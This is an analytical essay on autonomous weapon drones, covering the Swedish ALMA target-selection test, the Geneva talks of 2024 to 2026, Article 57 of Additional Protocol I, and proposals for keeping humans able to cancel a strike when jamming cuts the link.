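In September 2026 several outlets reported that a drone in Sweden had picked and struck a target by itself in January, over a snow-covered test range. The drone was ALMA, a BAE Systems design running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. According to InternetUA's retelling, it found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and released an explosive.

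People still set the limits of the mission and pressed the button to start it. Amir (2026) points out in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the area came from a map a human had drawn. A pilot was on standby but did not have to step in, and the drone stayed connected throughout, so someone could probably have aborted the strike at any point. The test suggests that the software can choose a target without help, but it did not cover what happens when nobody can intervene.

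Scaleout makes a stronger claim in its own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which describes a drone with "no operator in the loop, no network connection" finding and pursuing a target in the Swedish winter. The account names a different aircraft and different targets, so it may describe another flight in the same demonstration.

In Scaleout's account, a drone that loses sight of its selected target flies to the target's last known position and keeps looking rather than aborting, and it resumes the pursuit if it finds the target again. Scaleout considers a system that gives up as soon as it loses sight of the target "operationally brittle", which is right if the aim is to hit the target. The drone records when it last saw the target and how confident the identification was, and Scaleout says these records provide a basis for deciding whether to continue. A designer could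 use them to end a pursuit after, say, ten seconds, or if confidence is below a certain level, but Scaleout gives no such limit.

The software also updates its ranking during the flight, so a more valuable target that comes into view can replace the first. The people who launch the drone approve an area and a list of priorities, and may never know which vehicle they have approved an attack on. This is harmless on a test range, where everything inside the boundary is there to be attacked, but around a town the same boundary would enclose people and buildings that the mapmakers did not know about when they drew it.

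### Instructions in advance

Some scholars think that careful decisions before launch can replace much of live control. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", named after the advance care directives that patients write in case they later become unable to choose their own treatment. Commanders would agree beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do and in what circumstances, and would be responsible for the result.

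Devitt's main argument is that a person cannot think carefully about a two-second event or stay alert through a two-month voyage, but commanders can simulate both before the mission. They can slow the simulation down or speed it up, see where the weapon goes wrong and change its instructions. They can also consult lawyers and engineers, which nobody can do in the last half-minute of a drone's flight.

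By NATO's account, the crew member who saw the train at Grdelica had less than a second to react. A rule written in advance, such as breaking off the strike if anything moves onto the bridge, might have worked better if the weapon's software could have detected the train.

The comparison with medicine also shows a weakness in giving weapons advance instructions. Patients can normally change a care directive for as long as they can still decide for themselves, and when it takes effect, a doctor interprets it in light of what has happened since. A commander who loses the link can still decide but cannot tell the weapon. Its software then applies the instructions to whatever it detects, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Advance instructions can settle who is responsible for a strike, and may well improve it, but they do not allow anyone to change the decision once the link is lost.

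Devitt does not specify what a directive must contain. For a drone that may lose its link, a directive could set the permitted area, the kinds of target, the time limit and how much doubt is acceptable. Commanders could revise these limits before each launch, for example by shortening the time limit if truce talks were under way.

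## 2024 to 2026: the legal dispute over weapons that cannot be called back

Commanders may have a legal duty to stop an attack after launch, however carefully they wrote the weapon's instructions beforehand. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, though many lawyers think customary international law binds every state to much the same rule.

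The article does not specify who has to cancel an attack, or whether an army must keep the means to do so. It can be read narrowly, as binding only people who are able to cancel, or broadly, as also counting against giving up that ability.

Britain took the narrow view when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to those with the authority and practical possibility to cancel. An operator whose link fails 400 metres from the target cannot cancel, and so doesn't breach the duty when the drone hits. That is fair to the operator, but it means an army could escape the duty by building drones without a radio link. A crew watching video from a drone may have to turn it away if a bus pulls up beside the target, whereas without a link nobody would learn about the bus or have a duty to cancel.

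Norway defended something close to the broad reading at talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons on 1 September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said that Article 57 also imposes a duty of constant care, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. In Norway's view, a judgement made before activation may be enough, but not always. If the law requires a later judgement, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

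Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing".

The wording of Article 57(2)(b) fits the narrow reading better, because it deals with what to do when a fact emerges, not with which weapon to use. But another part of the same article covers much of what that reading leaves out. It requires people who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to limit harm to civilians. If a Russian unit had one Molniya on a fibre-optic cable and another without an antenna, and either could do the job, its commander would need a good reason to send the one that nobody can recall.

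Range, cost and danger to the crew could all be good reasons to give up the power to abort a strike, since what is feasible depends partly on military circumstances. The law therefore discourages giving up that power but seldom forbids it outright. An army that fits a receiver to a weapon and loses the signal to a jammer is in a better legal position than one that never fitted a receiver, because it took a precaution.

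### How far the comparison with artillery goes

Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and hardly anyone thinks that Article 57 bans artillery. Finland pointed out in Geneva that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. The broad reading therefore can't require every weapon to be recallable until impact.

Weapons differ greatly, however, in how long they spend beyond that point. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at a target at random, one every 30 minutes on average. The table shows the chance that at least one arrives after the last moment when anyone could cancel the strike.

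| Weapon | Time beyond recall | Chance that a civilian vehicle arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-on drone that loses its link 400 m from the target | 14.4 s | 0.8% |
| Artillery shell with a long flight | 90 s | 5% |
| Linkless drone flying 40 km at 60 km/h | 40 min | 74% |

Some vehicles would leave again before impact, so the last figure overstates the danger. Even so, the comparison with artillery is a good defence of lock-on guidance but not of drones that fly without a link. A drone that a person aimed half a minute ago, and that loses its link near the target, spends less time beyond recall than the shell does.

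The comparison with artillery leaves out that gunners usually fire many shells at a target and can stop between them. Article 57's duty to suspend applies to the whole attack, not to each shell, so if a bus appears after the second shell, they can comply by holding back the third. An army that launches ten linkless drones together has none left to hold back.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, raises a different problem in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). People who use a weapon that selects its own targets probably won't know whom or what it will strike, or when and where, whereas a shell goes roughly where a person aimed it.

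The difference in area can be large. If a shell endangers people within 50 metres of where it lands, the commander has to consider an area of less than one hundredth of a square kilometre, plus a margin for error. A drone that searches one square kilometre could strike anywhere in an area about 127 times as large. The commander can have someone check one farmhouse before firing, but probably not every farmhouse the drone might find.

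This objection applies only to weapons that select their own targets, not to a drone that locks on to a truck an operator picked or a missile with no communications link that is aimed at a bridge.

Defenders of onboard target selection can reply that a weapon with a camera, unlike a shell, can check what it is about to hit. Finland's delegate said that onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation, even after direct human control had ended. In the example above, to make the linkless drone as safe as the shell, its software would have to call off the strike on up to 93 percent of the flights when a vehicle arrived. That is demanding but not absurd if the software has to recognise a bus in daylight, and much harder if it has to recognise a person behind a wall or a soldier trying to surrender.

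The reply is strongest for weapons aimed at one fixed place, such as Storm Shadow, because a check can only cancel strikes. A weapon that searches for targets also makes strikes that no person chose. Its software has to be good enough to make up for the mistakes its search introduces, and no public evidence from combat shows that any current drone achieves this.

### What the Red Cross and the UN's experts propose

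From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met in Geneva to work on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a measure under which states should ensure that people can deactivate such a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

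The draft makes no exception for lost communications, but it hardly needs one, because the words "and/or" would allow a drone with no communications link to comply by having a timer. However, a timer that deactivates the drone after 45 minutes could not abort a strike 30 minutes into the flight.

Ireland proposed a stricter text at the September session, under which people would have to judge whether an attack was lawful and remain able to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defence, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react. That is a fair objection to a universal rule, but it has little bearing on a drone that flies for 40 minutes. Norway replied that the text didn't require constant control, only the ability to intervene when the law required a new judgement.

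The United States suggested measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible", and its delegate added that intervening is sometimes not feasible. The effect of this wording depends on when one judges feasibility. Once a jammer has cut the link, aborting is impossible and the measure requires nothing. But when engineers were designing the drone, it may have been quite feasible to include a receiver or a cable.

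China's delegate said that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. But China proposed only that developers include suitable deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", which leaves developers to decide when these are needed.

| Proposal | Weapon jammed near the target | Weapon with no link from launch |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Complies if it can deactivate itself | Complies if it can deactivate itself |
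| Ireland | Fails on a literal reading, but may pass on Norway's | Fails if circumstances call for a new judgement |
| United States | Probably complies | Depends on whether a link was feasible |
| China | Probably complies | Probably complies |

The Red Cross doesn't ask for a permanent link either. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. But the Red Cross counts the ability to deactivate the weapon among the minimum measures that states must not treat as optional, and the delegate mentioned no exception for jamming. It remains unclear how a user would deactivate a weapon that can no longer receive commands.

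Other proposals in ICRC (2026) would reduce the need for an abort. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house is military only while soldiers are using it, and they may leave and a family may return while the drone is in the air. A tank can also stop being a proper target, for instance if its crew surrenders, but this happens less often.

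These limits would have ruled out the reported test near Bakhmut, in which the drones were supposed to attack any soldier they saw. They would also have ruled out sending an autonomous drone to pick out a propane tank at a petrol station.

### The report that the experts adopted

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others weakened several provisions, and the final text no longer refers to predictability or reliability.

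Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation measure among the cuts, which is some evidence that it survived in some form. The final text no longer refers to design and development. That cut may matter just as much for aborts, because engineers decide during those stages whether a weapon will have a receiver, and an operator can't add one after launch.

The report also covers fewer weapons than the dispute over jamming does. According to Lundgren and Wood, it describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the operator. Hours before the report was adopted, the chair explained how this description applies to groups of targets, a United Nations transcript shows. A weapon can fall outside the description if military personnel have picked out the particular formation it attacks, but it is covered if they have set only a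 class of target and the weapon chooses within that class.

The report does not seem to cover most lock-on guidance, because an operator has already picked the target. Article 57 still applies to attacks that use this guidance, as it does to attacks with any other weapon. But a new agreement that copied the expert group's description would not cover the last 14 seconds of an ordinary FPV strike under jamming.

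The chair also stressed that whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended. A drone that normally waits for approval might therefore fit if its software would let it attack without approval. The HX-2 could be such a drone, depending on which account of its software is right.

### Two more years of talks

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the convention agreed to start developing rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

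The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed.

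Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The less hopeful view seems more accurate for the power to abort a strike, because the states agreed on a process, and the expert report that will probably inform it creates no new duties by itself. Türkiye put that understanding on record before it joined the consensus.

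These weapons can also change a lot in two years. Russia removed the V2U's modem and fitted another within about half a year, so a rule that mentions particular kinds of radio could be out of date before states sign it.

### Ukraine's ban and the talks on loosening it

Ukraine already bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites *New Scientist*. At the June 2026 press event where Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut test, officials indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules. There appears to be no public account of what the talks have produced.

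The evidence is second-hand and does not show how far the ban goes. A drone that attacks a truck will probably kill the driver, but it is unclear whether Ukraine would count that as targeting a person. It is also unclear whether the ban already applied at the time of the Bakhmut test, or whether an exception covered the test.

As described, the ban requires a person to approve a strike but does not require that anyone be able to cancel it. A drone that loses its link after an operator has marked a soldier as its target apparently complies, so Ukraine can keep the ban and still use drones that operators cannot stop in the last seconds of an attack.

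For the same reason, jamming is a weaker argument for relaxing the ban than it appears. If an operator can approve the target from 1 or 2 kilometres away, lock-on guidance will get the drone past a small jammer beside the target. Relaxing the ban would help mainly where jamming or distance prevents approval, or where Ukraine has too few operators. Those are real military problems, but relaxing the ban to solve them would let software decide which people to attack.

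Ukraine has meanwhile supported fairly strong language in Geneva. On 2 September its delegate said that simulations used to test autonomous weapons must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, according to another United Nations transcript. Supporting such safeguards can be consistent with relaxing the ban at home, since a state can test a weapon carefully and still let it choose its own targets. But relaxing the ban would be harder to reconcile with the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people.

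### Which rule could work under jamming

A rule requiring a working link until impact would best protect the ability to abort a strike. But armies would have a strong motive to ignore it, because an enemy could stop most of their attacks by switching on a jammer.

A more modest rule could require every weapon with a long flight to carry a receiver and obey any genuine abort command that arrives. An army would not break this rule if jamming blocked the command. If a drone flies 40 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour and a jammer blocks its link for the last 5 kilometres, commanders could recall it during the first 35 minutes. They would need a relay or satellite to reach the drone, and jammers along the front might interrupt the link earlier. But even an unreliable link would give them some chance to stop a strike.

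Investigators could partly check compliance from wreckage, which may show whether a drone had an antenna, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. It would be harder to show that the receiver worked or that anyone was watching for reasons to abort.

A required lost-link default works even if no signal reaches the weapon. However, a default of aborting has the same weakness as a required link, and a unit could quietly change the software setting. A narrower default like the Pentagon's 2012 rule, which barred only the choice of new targets, would be easier to accept. It would barely affect users of lock-on guidance, but it would stop the autonomous searches that are a linkless drone's main advantage, so countries developing such drones would probably resist it.

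Limits on place, time and target are the least vulnerable to jamming because the weapon can apply them without contact with its operator, provided it doesn't need satellite navigation to know where it is. They also reduce the number of people at risk. If a drone may search one square kilometre for 10 minutes instead of four square kilometres for 40, and civilians pass through evenly, it will have about one sixteenth as many chances to encounter them.

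States have accepted such limits before. Ukraine's delegate said the proposed measures have parallels in the Hague agreements of 1907, one of which banned torpedoes that remained dangerous after missing, since nobody could call them back. Navies had a selfish reason to agree, because a live torpedo adrift could sink their own ships. When a drone expires over enemy territory, its owner gains less.

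Some states in Geneva objected even to these limits. China wanted to keep the reference to types of target but objected to the references to scale, duration and area. Israel wanted the text to present the limits as examples, not requirements. Norway wanted to restore a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make before a person authorises more, which would give commanders a pause similar to the one a gunner has between shells.

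A sensible rule could combine these limits with the modest requirement for a receiver. The limits would still work in the seconds when no command can arrive, and the receiver would let people act on information the weapon can't detect. If states also adopted Ukraine's standard for realistic testing, they would have to jam the weapon during trials and try to abort its attack.
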